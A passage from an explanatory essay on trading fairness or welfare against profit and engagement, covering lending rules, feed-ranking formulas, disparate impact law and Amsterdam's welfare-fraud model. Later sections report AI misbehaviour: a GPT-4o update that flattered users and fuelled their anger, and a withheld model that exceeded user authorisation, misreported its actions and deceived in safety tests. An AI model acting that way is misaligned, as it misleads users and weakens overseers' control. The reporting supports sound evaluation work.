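This method requires knowing how both loans and refusals affect people. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged on average, although they show how to drop that assumption. If refusals drove people to a loan shark and they lost 1 unit each as a result, even applicants with a score of 0.4 would be better off with the loan, since they would lose only 0.8.

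### Equality, priority and the worst-off

Adding up everyone's welfare ignores how it is distributed. A person who cares about distribution might want the groups to be as equal as possible. Another might follow maximin, a principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls, and want the worst-off to be as well off as possible. A third might be a prioritarian, who thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. These views lead to different rules for the lender.

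| Rule | A's welfare | B's welfare | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 0.8 for everyone | 420 | 210 | 450 |
| Cut-off of 0.5 for everyone | 495 | 310 | 275 |
| 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B | 420 | 310 | 350 |
| Only 300 of the best applicants in each group | 210 | 210 | 300 |

The last rule makes the groups exactly equal by refusing 300 of A's best applicants. Compared with the most profitable rule, it halves A's welfare and leaves B no better off. Compared with a cut-off of 0.5, it is worse for both groups. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the levelling-down objection to equality, and it applies to fairness measures too. Rolf and colleagues cite a proof by Hu and Chen that always preferring the "more fair" of two classifiers sometimes means choosing one that makes no group better off.

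Egalitarians can answer that equality is only one of their values, so they may regret the gap between A and B without wanting to close it by levelling down. Levelling down can also help the worse-off group when people compete for the same thing. If the lender had money for only 600 loans, refusing people in A would free up loans for people in B.

Levelling down does not improve a rule's ranking under maximin. The second and third rules both give B its highest possible welfare, so they tie, and the lender has to decide whether A's extra 75 units are worth another 75 units of profit. Champion discusses a machine-learning version called minimax Pareto fairness, which helps the worst-off group as much as possible but selects only from models on the Pareto frontier, so no group loses accuracy unless another gains. Some other methods that focus on the worst-off group lack this safeguard, and Champion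 suggests that an organisation using one may not be giving due consideration to the people it judges.

A prioritarian could give benefits to B twice the weight of benefits to A. With a basic weight of 0.6, the lender would then follow the third rule, approving applicants with a score of 0.75 from B but not from A. A large benefit to A could still outweigh a small one to B, which is never possible under maximin.

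All of these calculations treat each group as if it were one person. B contains 300 applicants with better prospects than 400 of the applicants in A, and they would also get any bonus for being in B. But maximin gives strange results when applied to individuals. The worst-off person is a borrower who defaults and loses 2 units, and the only way to guarantee that nobody does is to stop lending. Using each person's expected benefit avoids that conclusion, but then maximin ranks cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.5 equally, because the worst-off applicants are those refused, who get zero under both.

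### Learning the weight from people's choices

Managers can usually say which of two results they prefer, even though few could say what a unit of borrowers' welfare is worth. Computer scientists use a method called metric elicitation to work out the weight a manager puts on welfare relative to profit from such choices. A manager might compare the current rule with a hypothetical one that earns 50 units less profit and gives borrowers 25 units more welfare. Choosing the hypothetical rule implies a weight of at least 2. If the manager prefers the current rule, the next alternative might give borrowers 50 units more for the same loss of profit, which tests whether the weight is at least 1. Each answer halves the range of possible weights, so five answers can narrow a range from 0 to 4 down to a width of one-eighth.

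The lender in the example needs only one question, whether 175 units of borrowers' welfare are worth 175 units of profit. Asking it again from different starting points could still show that a single weight doesn't describe what the manager cares about. Someone might give up a unit of profit for a unit of borrowers' welfare when borrowers are doing badly but refuse when they are doing well, as a prioritarian would. Someone else might give inconsistent answers because the questions are unfamiliar. A manager's choices also reveal only the manager's values. Borrowers would probably choose a higher weight on their welfare and shareholders a lower one, and the method doesn't determine whose answers should count.

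Champion compares choosing the priorities before training with training many models first and letting people pick from the frontier. Choosing first is quicker when people know what they want, and mapping the frontier helps when they don't. But evenly spaced weights may miss parts of the frontier. The lender would see no change at weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, then 700 new loans at once when the weight passes 1. To find the rules in between, it could set a minimum for borrowers' welfare instead. For example, a minimum of 700 means 280 extra loans and a profit of 380.

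For people who can't state a preference even then, Champion mentions "knee" solutions, where the frontier bends sharply. Moving away from a knee gains a little on one aim and loses a lot on another. The YouTube frontier may have a knee near its high-engagement end, where the first gains in quality reduced engagement only a little. The lender's frontier is a straight line, so it has no knee, and somebody still has to choose a point on it.

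### Objections to setting a weight

One objection is that nobody has the authority to choose the weight. Borrowers didn't elect the bank's managers, and shareholders hired those managers to make money. O'Neil agrees that neither she nor a lone Facebook engineer should settle such questions. But a lender that pursues only profit is already using a weight of zero. Its managers might defend zero on the grounds that their shareholders approved it and the law sets the limits, but that argument is about who should choose the weight, not whether zero is the right one.

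The choice of weight may also matter less than how much borrowers lose when they default. If they lost 3 units instead of 2, applicants with a score of 0.75 would gain nothing on average, and no weight would justify lending to them. If they lost 1 unit, a weight of 0.5 would be enough. A lender's board could try to find out what happens to borrowers who default before arguing about the weight.

A welfare weight can be paternalistic, too. The lender that earns late fees would turn away applicants with a score of 0.4 if it gave their welfare a weight of just 0.125. Those people asked for the loan, and some may know things about their prospects that the score leaves out. The case for refusing them is stronger if the lender hid the fees than if it explained them clearly.

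Another objection is that some values don't fit on a common scale. The welfare total of 805 is the 1,335 units gained by people who repay minus the 530 lost by the 265 who default. A weighted sum allows enough small gains to outweigh any loss, however serious. Many people would reject that reasoning in a criminal court, where convicting an innocent person is wrong even if it makes many others slightly safer. An organisation can keep such values out of the sum by setting a limit it won't cross, such as never using certain private information. It then has to accept any loss of effectiveness that results, and anyone who wants to relax the limit when that loss becomes large is weighing the two values after all. Rolf and colleagues concede that their method leaves the hardest part, defining and measuring welfare, to others.

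A lender's competitors may also not follow its example. O'Neil expects fairness to reduce profit in general, so the first company to adopt it will be at a disadvantage. In the example, the lender uses 175 units of profit from its best borrowers to cover losses on the rest. A rival that lends only to the best borrowers could charge them about a fifth of a unit less on each repaid loan and still make the same profit of 275. If those borrowers switched, the first lender would be left with 700 loans that lose money. O'Neil therefore wants laws that bind every company, so that firms compete on other things, such as service.

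This objection is weaker where little or no effectiveness is lost. Few users would leave a video site over a 0.1% change in engagement, and a lender that finds a fairer model with the same profit gives its rivals no advantage. The objection also barely applies to courts and child protection agencies, which have no competitors to lose business to.

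## Engagement measures in feeds and chatbots

Social media companies also choose weights, though they seldom weigh profit directly against their users' welfare. They weigh user actions such as clicks and comments against each other, and treat each action as a sign of what people want to see. These actions, which the industry calls engagement, serve as a proxy for what users value, much as medical costs served as a proxy for illness.

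### How a feed ranks posts

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes how platforms usually rank posts. The paper grew out of a one-day workshop with staff from seven major platforms, and it also draws on public evidence and leaked company documents. When someone opens the app, models estimate the chance that this person will like, share or comment on each available post. The program multiplies each chance by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals first. For quantities such as watch time, a model can predict the amount instead.

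Suppose one friend posts a family photo and another starts a political argument. Facebook used the weights below in 2018, but the percentages are invented.

| Action | Weight | Chance for the photo | Chance for the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 5% | 6% |
| Long comment | 30 | 1% | 4% |
| Total score | | 0.85 | 1.55 |

The argument ranks first, although the user is six times as likely to like the photo. The photo would rank first if a long comment were worth less than about 6.7 points. The right order depends on how much a comment is worth compared with a like, which better predictions would not settle.

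Ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave a mostly chronological feed to some users, who over the next three months spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. These experiments compare a chronological feed with the whole ranking formula, which often has hundreds of terms, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from predicted engagement alone.

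### What a two-week test can detect

Companies test a proposed change to the formula with an A/B test, randomly assigning some users to the new version and others to the current one, then comparing the two groups' averages. Cunningham and colleagues report that the tests used to decide whether to launch a change typically run for one or two weeks and track measures such as clicks and posts seen. Teams may also have goals for the next six to twelve months, which they check against a holdout group that never received the new features. The company as a whole may care most about retention, or how many people keep coming back. A firm can therefore sincerely aim for retention but approve each change because of its effect on clicks.

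Short tests favour clicks partly because of statistical noise. Suppose a test compares two versions with 100,000 users each, who click 50 times a week on average with a standard deviation of 50, and 80% of them return the following week. The two groups will typically differ by about 0.22 clicks per user and 0.18 percentage points in the return rate by chance. A change that adds 1% to clicks, or 0.5 per user, will often stand out from this noise, but one that adds 0.1 points to the return rate probably won't, even though it would bring back a million more people on a platform with a billion users. Each group would need about 1.3 million users for that effect to be twice the typical chance difference.

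A larger test can't detect an effect that hasn't happened yet. People who are tired of clickbait may keep clicking on it for weeks before they start to use the site less. Cunningham and colleagues collected three cases in which the early result was the opposite of the long-term one.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout group after three months |
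| Facebook removed some quality signals for a random group of users | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube began counting watch time as well as clicks in 2012 | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |

The first two changes involve quality signals, which are scores for a post that do not depend on who is looking at it. A company may get them from paid raters, a model trained on the raters' labels, or simple rules. In Facebook's experiment, the most important signals identified clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts. Most platforms give quality signals substantial weight, and the workshop participants generally believed that many of these signals increase long-term retention.

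Three cases are a small sample, and companies are more likely to publicise a sacrifice that benefited them than one that didn't. The cases also show only that some low-quality material drives people away. Material that harms users but keeps them coming back would pass even a two-year test of retention, so a company would need some other reason to reduce it.

A company also cannot easily work out which weights would maximise retention. Testing even a small part of the possible combinations would take many large, long experiments. Records of ordinary use are plentiful, but people who comment a lot differ from other users in many ways, so their loyalty may have little to do with commenting. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the platforms have no agreed solution, but they use a rule of thumb that actions requiring more effort, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, better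 predict whether a user will stay.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018, Facebook adopted an engagement measure that gave much more weight to interactions that took more effort. Its users were commenting, liking and resharing less in late 2017 than before, according to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. The company responded with "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which was meant to favour contact between friends and family. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the point values: a like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

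Before it chose these numbers, the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to KVIA. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. But a person can value a long comment from a close friend without wanting to see more of the posts that attract long comments.

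BuzzFeed, which depended on Facebook for much of its audience, soon complained about the difference. Its chief executive, Jonah Peretti, pointed to a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reports that many of the comments came from people criticising BuzzFeed for the post or arguing with each other about race. At 30 points each, 16,000 comments would count for as much as 480,000 likes, whether the commenters were pleased or angry. Peretti said that BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers.

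BuzzFeed had a commercial interest, but Facebook's own staff found similar patterns. Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* recounts that an employee had warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. A report that year by the analytics firm NewsWhip, described by Nieman Lab (2021), found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns.

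Facebook revised the weights several times. By September 2020, a reaction emoji was worth between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. The company eventually cut the angry reaction to zero points, and *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds* reports that this had no effect on engagement. In 2021, it stopped using predicted comments or shares to raise political posts in the feed. A Facebook spokesperson said that the company had tested several versions of MSI before launch and that the goal had stayed the same while the formula changed.

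Weighting the angry reaction was the clearest mistake, since removing the weight did not worsen anything Facebook was measuring. The overall effect of MSI on users is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which it raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between those who had MSI and those who had gone without it for six months. However, such experiments compare users who share one network. If publishers write angrier posts because MSI rewards them, people in both groups will see those posts, and the comparison will miss the effect.

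### An audit of Twitter's ranking

People sometimes defend engagement ranking by saying that it gives users what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) tested this claim by asking Twitter users. Around the time of the study, Twitter's formula predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and spending at least two minutes on it.

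In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and covered the screen so the person couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was and whether it attacked the other side.

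The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations of the ratings in the chronological feed. The standard deviation measures how much those ratings normally vary.

| Measure | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
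| Readers' feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the tweets in the ranked feed overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Their choice of whom to follow can't explain the extra anger, because the chronological feed already reflects that choice. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when they had the ranked feed, so a test based on time spent would have counted the ranking as a success.

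Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, −1 if they didn't and 0 if they were indifferent, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and it made users happier. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents, so attacks on the user's own side were rarer while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

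Asking people what they want also has a drawback, because many want to hear from people who agree with them. The researchers partly remedied this by choosing tweets without hostility when several had the same score, instead of picking at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side.

The third feed had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had picked half of them. With a larger pool, the feed might have included polite tweets from political opponents that users were glad to see. The participants were also younger than Twitter users generally and more likely to be Democrats. The audit measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months found no significant effect of the ranking on how users felt about their political opponents.

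### Signals other than engagement

A chronological feed is not an obvious improvement either. In the 2020 experiments, it increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the normal rankings already included quality signals, which were partly lost in the chronological feed.

A company can also ask users about a small random sample of posts and train a model to predict their answers for the rest. It can then give the predicted answer a weight in the formula, just like a predicted click. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

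Predictions of users' survey answers are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model explains around 4% of the variation. The answers also depend heavily on the wording. People respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make others angry. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A question chosen that way is a weaker measure of what users think than it appears to be.

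Buttons for hiding or rejecting a post give more direct evidence, but on most platforms only a few percent of users use them. Even so, when Facebook used this feedback to predict which posts people would dislike, survey ratings of "worth your time" rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%. Platforms can also look at who engages with a post. A Facebook study found that comments popular with people of different political views tended to be of much higher quality than comments popular with only one side. A ranking that uses this signal still relies on engagement, but it gives less advantage to arguments that excite only one side.

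### How GPT-4o became sycophantic

Chatbot companies also collect users' reactions and can use them to train the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this went wrong with GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. In one stage of training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the model is adjusted to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. As in a feed, the result depends on how much weight each signal gets.

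In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked good alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

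A small example shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal rates a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback has 20% of the total weight, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The two answers tie when feedback has a third of the weight. OpenAI's account does not give the real weights.

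OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before launch. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and launched it.

The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, users' preferences between answers, and patterns of use. If training had taught the model to please people at the expense of good advice, a test of whether people were pleased would make the fault look like an improvement. The testers had less data, but they judged the model by a different standard.

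OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on April 25, 2025, changed the model's standing instructions two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on April 28. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first public explanation, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Facebook and YouTube had already had the same problem with clickbait.

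OpenAI then changed its criteria for launching a model. It had used tests for deception and made-up facts mostly to track progress, but it said that these faults, along with problems of reliability and personality, could now stop a launch. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some models early. The company committed to blocking a model on testers' judgment even when the A/B tests look good. This lets a few employees overrule the preferences of many users, which is hard to justify in general but easy to justify when the users' ratings helped cause the fault.

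### Accepting a lower score

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October for complex tasks carried out without human help. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness", one of the company's own measures, but fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what it had done, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. OpenAI's safety tests also found more deception than in the previous version.

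Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and having it persist when it runs into difficulty. Suppose one model finishes 80 tasks out of 100 and stops to ask for help with the rest. Another finishes 90, but exceeds its permissions in five of them. A company that counts only finished tasks will prefer the second model. A company that thinks one breach is worse than losing two finished tasks will prefer the first. OpenAI described its safety standard as a requirement for release, so a higher completion rate could not make up for failing to meet it. It did not publish a weight for breaches relative to finished tasks.

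The Chinese company Moonshot chose to weaken a model rather than withhold it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, is open-weight, which means that anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, and Moonshot can't recall it if people misuse it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do.

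| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

In the test, a model tries to exploit real flaws in software. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's model without the cuts but falls slightly behind with them, which fits Moonshot's stated aim. The loss was modest, since the released model keeps about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. The cuts may also have had little effect on customers. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of ordinary coding work, just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, although only a score for the uncut version would show whether the cuts lowered that result. For a defender of computer systems, the comparison with Kimi K3 matters more,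 because the new model solves more than twice as many of the hacking tasks.

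## Who sets the criteria, and what the law requires

OpenAI set its own standard for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and could have set a lower one. Lenders, employers and public agencies have less freedom, because anti-discrimination law covers many of their decisions. But the law seldom sets a numerical threshold, so people inside these organisations still make most of the choices.

### Who decides inside a lender

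In interviews with Black and colleagues, everyone from a lender covered by US fair lending law described a unit that checks the firm's compliance. Its staff usually start by sorting models by risk, and they look most closely at those that decide who gets a loan or at what price. They then review each input, and some keep red, yellow and green lists. Modellers may not use a red input, a yellow one needs more analysis, and a green one has a clear link to creditworthiness. For the riskiest models, the staff also compare results across groups, using measures such as the adverse impact ratio. Outside mortgage lending, firms seldom know their applicants' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses.

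When staff find a disparity, they look for a fairer model, but some search much more thoroughly than others. Most interviewees described a method called drop-one, in which the team removes one input, retrains the model, puts the input back and tries the next. Several thought it was out of date. A complex model may have hundreds of inputs that carry overlapping information, so removing one often changes little. A few firms instead trained thousands of models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. One lawyer's firm often didn't test standard credit models at all, partly because nobody was sure what they would change if they found a disparity.

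The fair lending unit can only advise. Business managers decide whether to adopt the fairer model, weighing its cost against the legal risk of keeping the old one. They also decide how much performance the firm will give up. Black and colleagues found that firms nearly always settled this ad hoc, through arguments between the staff responsible for a model's performance and those responsible for fair lending. One interviewee called the question "the source of half of my misery in life." A former regulator had seen several companies that allowed no loss of performance and defended this by pointing to their profits.

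Even a firm with a fixed tolerance has to decide what to measure. If the lender in the example lowered its cut-off from 0.8 to 0.5 for everyone, the gap in approval rates would shrink from 30 percentage points to 20. Profit would fall by 39%, far more than a 2% tolerance allows. But accuracy would rise, and AUC would stay the same because the scores would not change, so the proposal would pass if the tolerance applied to either of those measures. A 2% tolerance on profit would let the lender give up 9 units of profit, enough to make 36 more loans to B's applicants with a score of 0.75. Those loans would narrow the gap only to 26.4 points.

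A tolerance of zero is hard to apply sensibly, because test results vary by chance. If a lender measures accuracy on 2,000 past applicants, the result will typically be off by about one percentage point, so a fairer model that scores half a point lower may be just as accurate. Two interviewees from outside firms also thought it unjust that lenders accept larger losses from ageing models than from fairer ones.

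Some lenders use tests that cannot detect errors in their own records. One interviewee's firm compared the default rate its model predicted for each group with that group's past rate, and considered the model low risk if it did not widen the difference between groups. The lender that lists some of B's repaid loans as defaults would pass this test, because its model reproduces the faulty records.

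### Why lenders do this work

The interviewees said examinations by regulators drove their work more than lawsuits did. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law mostly waits for someone to complain. Financial regulators can send examiners into a lender without a complaint, ask to see its tests and tell it to fix any weaknesses. A lawyer at one lender said the firm searched for fairer models mainly to avoid "an unpleasant fair lending exam". Lawsuits are probably a weaker threat because a rejected applicant rarely knows how the lender treated anyone else. An interviewee who knew the insurance industry had not seen regular testing there and did not expect any until the law required it.

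Fair lending law covers several characteristics, including age and religion, but one engineer said that firms mostly tested for disparities by race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that. Much of the work is documentation. When a firm wants to launch a model that has a disparity, its staff often write the regulator a memo covering the model's inputs, performance, test results and any fairer models they rejected. Another engineer saw a large difference between showing that a firm had tried and actually wanting to find a better model.

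Some interviewees wanted regulators to say how much loss of performance a firm should accept. A fixed figure of 2%, for example, would have helped fair lending staff whose managers allowed no loss, but it might have discouraged other firms from accepting more. The lack of detailed rules let some firms experiment, and one engineer's firm found a technique from recent research far more effective than drop-one.

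Black and colleagues interviewed no one from smaller lenders or state regulators, and compliance staff have reasons to describe their firms favourably. They also did the interviews before the federal government withdrew much of this supervision.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A city may have to balance fairness against an aim other than profit, such as preventing fraud. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, it used 15 pieces of information and labelled each application as worth investigating or not. An employee then checked the result. The model was trained on past applications that had needed further investigation, so any bias in caseworkers' choices of whom to investigate could affect its predictions.

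The city wanted the burden of wrongful investigations to fall equally on different groups. This protects people who have done nothing wrong, but it leaves other kinds of unfairness. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applications from women and 200 of 1,000 from men contain a serious problem. If the model finds half of the problems in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the sound applications in each, the burden is equal. But 64% of the women it flags have done nothing wrong, compared with 44% of the men.

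In *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, the technology speaker Mark says the first version of the model wrongly flagged migrants and men too often. The city responded by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Engineers commonly choose weights that remove the link between group and outcome. If investigators had found problems in 60 of 100 past cases involving migrants and 40 of 100 involving Dutch nationals, engineers could multiply the migrants' problem cases by 5/6 and their sound cases by 5/4, then swap those weights for Dutch nationals. Both groups would then have a weighted problem rate of 50%.

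The city also consulted the Participatieraad, a citizen council on work and income, which advised on the model's design and use, according to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024). The council objected to the project, but the city still ran a pilot on real applications from April to July 2023.

In the pilot, the bias changed direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project using versions of the model and data that the city released after a public records request. They reported in 2025 that the city found the system neither fair nor effective. The city then scrapped it, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the investigation.

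Reweighting balances a model's training records, but this does not guarantee equal error rates among new applicants. Correcting a bias by nationality can also change the error rates for men and women. Chance could explain part of a reversal like this. If a pilot included 400 sound applications from each group and the model wrongly flagged an average of 10% of each, the measured rates would still typically differ by about two percentage points.

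The pilot served its purpose by revealing faults that remained after the city had revised the model. But scrapping Smart Check did not show that the old process was fair. Caseworkers also decide whom to investigate, and they may make more mistakes about some groups than others. To find out whether scrapping the model had protected applicants, the city would have to measure the caseworkers' wrongful investigations in the same way.

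### The three steps of disparate impact law

US law prohibits two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms a protected group more than others and is not justified by business need. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on general tests, but had not shown that either requirement predicted how well people would do the job.

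A disparate impact case has up to three steps:

1. The person suing identifies a practice and shows that it produces substantially worse results for a protected group.
2. The firm shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same need with a smaller disparity.

The wording and the burden of proof vary between laws. A recent Illinois law, described by the law firm Orrick in *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026), covers the second and third steps together. It prohibits a lending practice with a discriminatory effect if the practice is unnecessary for a substantial and legitimate interest, or if another practice could serve that interest.

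In the lending example, an applicant from group B could pass the first step by pointing to the adverse impact ratio of 0.5. A ratio below 0.8 does not make a practice unlawful, but it often leads to further questions. At the second step, the lender could show that lending to any applicant it refuses would lose money on average. The applicant would then need to identify a less discriminatory alternative. There is no good alternative using the lender's original scores, because lowering the cut-off to 0.5 for everyone would reduce the lender's profit from 450 units to 275.

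The applicant would have a much stronger case if the lender used the imperfect model, with its 40-point gap, when another model earned the same 400 units with a 20-point gap. The third step therefore depends on which models the lender found, or could have found with a reasonable search, which is why lenders document their searches.

The law does not specify how much an alternative may cost. If the fairer model earned 396 units instead of 400, the applicant could argue that it served the same need almost equally well, and the lender could disagree. According to Black and colleagues, some lenders were comfortable justifying a disparity by the profit they expected to lose without it, and one lawyer did not think lenders had to make unprofitable decisions. But even if a firm need not lend at a loss, it does not follow that it may reject any reduction in profit, and the model that earns 396 units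 is still profitable.

### Why separate cut-offs are legally risky

As the lending example showed, the cheapest way to equalise approval rates is to use a different cut-off for each group. An applicant from group A who was refused with a score of 0.75 could then sue for disparate treatment, because the lender would have approved someone from group B with the same score.

A wish to avoid disparate impact is not always a defence. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion test for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

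Choosing a fairer model before using it is easier to defend, because every applicant faces the same model and the same cut-off. The legal staff at one firm in the interviews approved a search that used demographic data to compare finished models but not to train them. Many lenders are more cautious and keep demographic data away from the people who build models. Some also hide the fairness test results. One engineer explained that model builders would learn that a model had to change but not what was wrong with it.

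Another lender gave its model builders a tool that measured disparities without showing anyone's race. It limited how often they could use the tool, because someone who tested 150 versions of a model might learn enough from the results to use race indirectly. Testing many versions could also lead to a fairer model, so the limit reduces both a legal risk and the chance of finding one.

Black and colleagues disagree with the common industry view that the law forbids any use of demographic data while building a model. But a lender's lawyers have to consider what a court might decide, and an old method such as drop-one looks safer to them than a newer one that regulators have not approved. As a result, many lenders do not use the methods researchers consider most effective.

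US law had long allowed openly favouring disadvantaged groups in some cases. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders could create special purpose credit programs for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. Such a program, with a documented need, was the nearest lawful equivalent to a lower cut-off for group B.

### The federal withdrawal in 2026

On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, published a rule that removed disparate impact from the regulation. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and put new limits on special purpose credit programs. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which opposes the rule, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal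 Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that it practically eliminates such programs at for-profit lenders. The rule therefore weakens the pressure on lenders to find fairer neutral practices and makes it harder for them to help a group directly.

Before the rule, the CFPB had announced in a memo that it would not examine lenders for bias based on statistical evidence alone. Black and colleagues write that this essentially ended its reviews of disparate impact. CFPB supervision was the main reason lenders did this work, but it depended on the priorities of whoever ran the agency.

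The rule changes what the CFPB will enforce, but only the courts can settle whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself prohibits disparate impact. Courts have consistently found that it does, according to Black and colleagues. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's new reading (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). A lender that stops testing for disparate impact now could therefore face claims over the loans it refused in the meantime.

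By the end of October 2026, opponents had filed two lawsuits against the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three other organisations sued in Washington, DC, on May 27, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its authority, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Two of the other plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test their models for discrimination, so they have both expertise and a commercial interest in the old rule. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit in federal court there. It challenges all three changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

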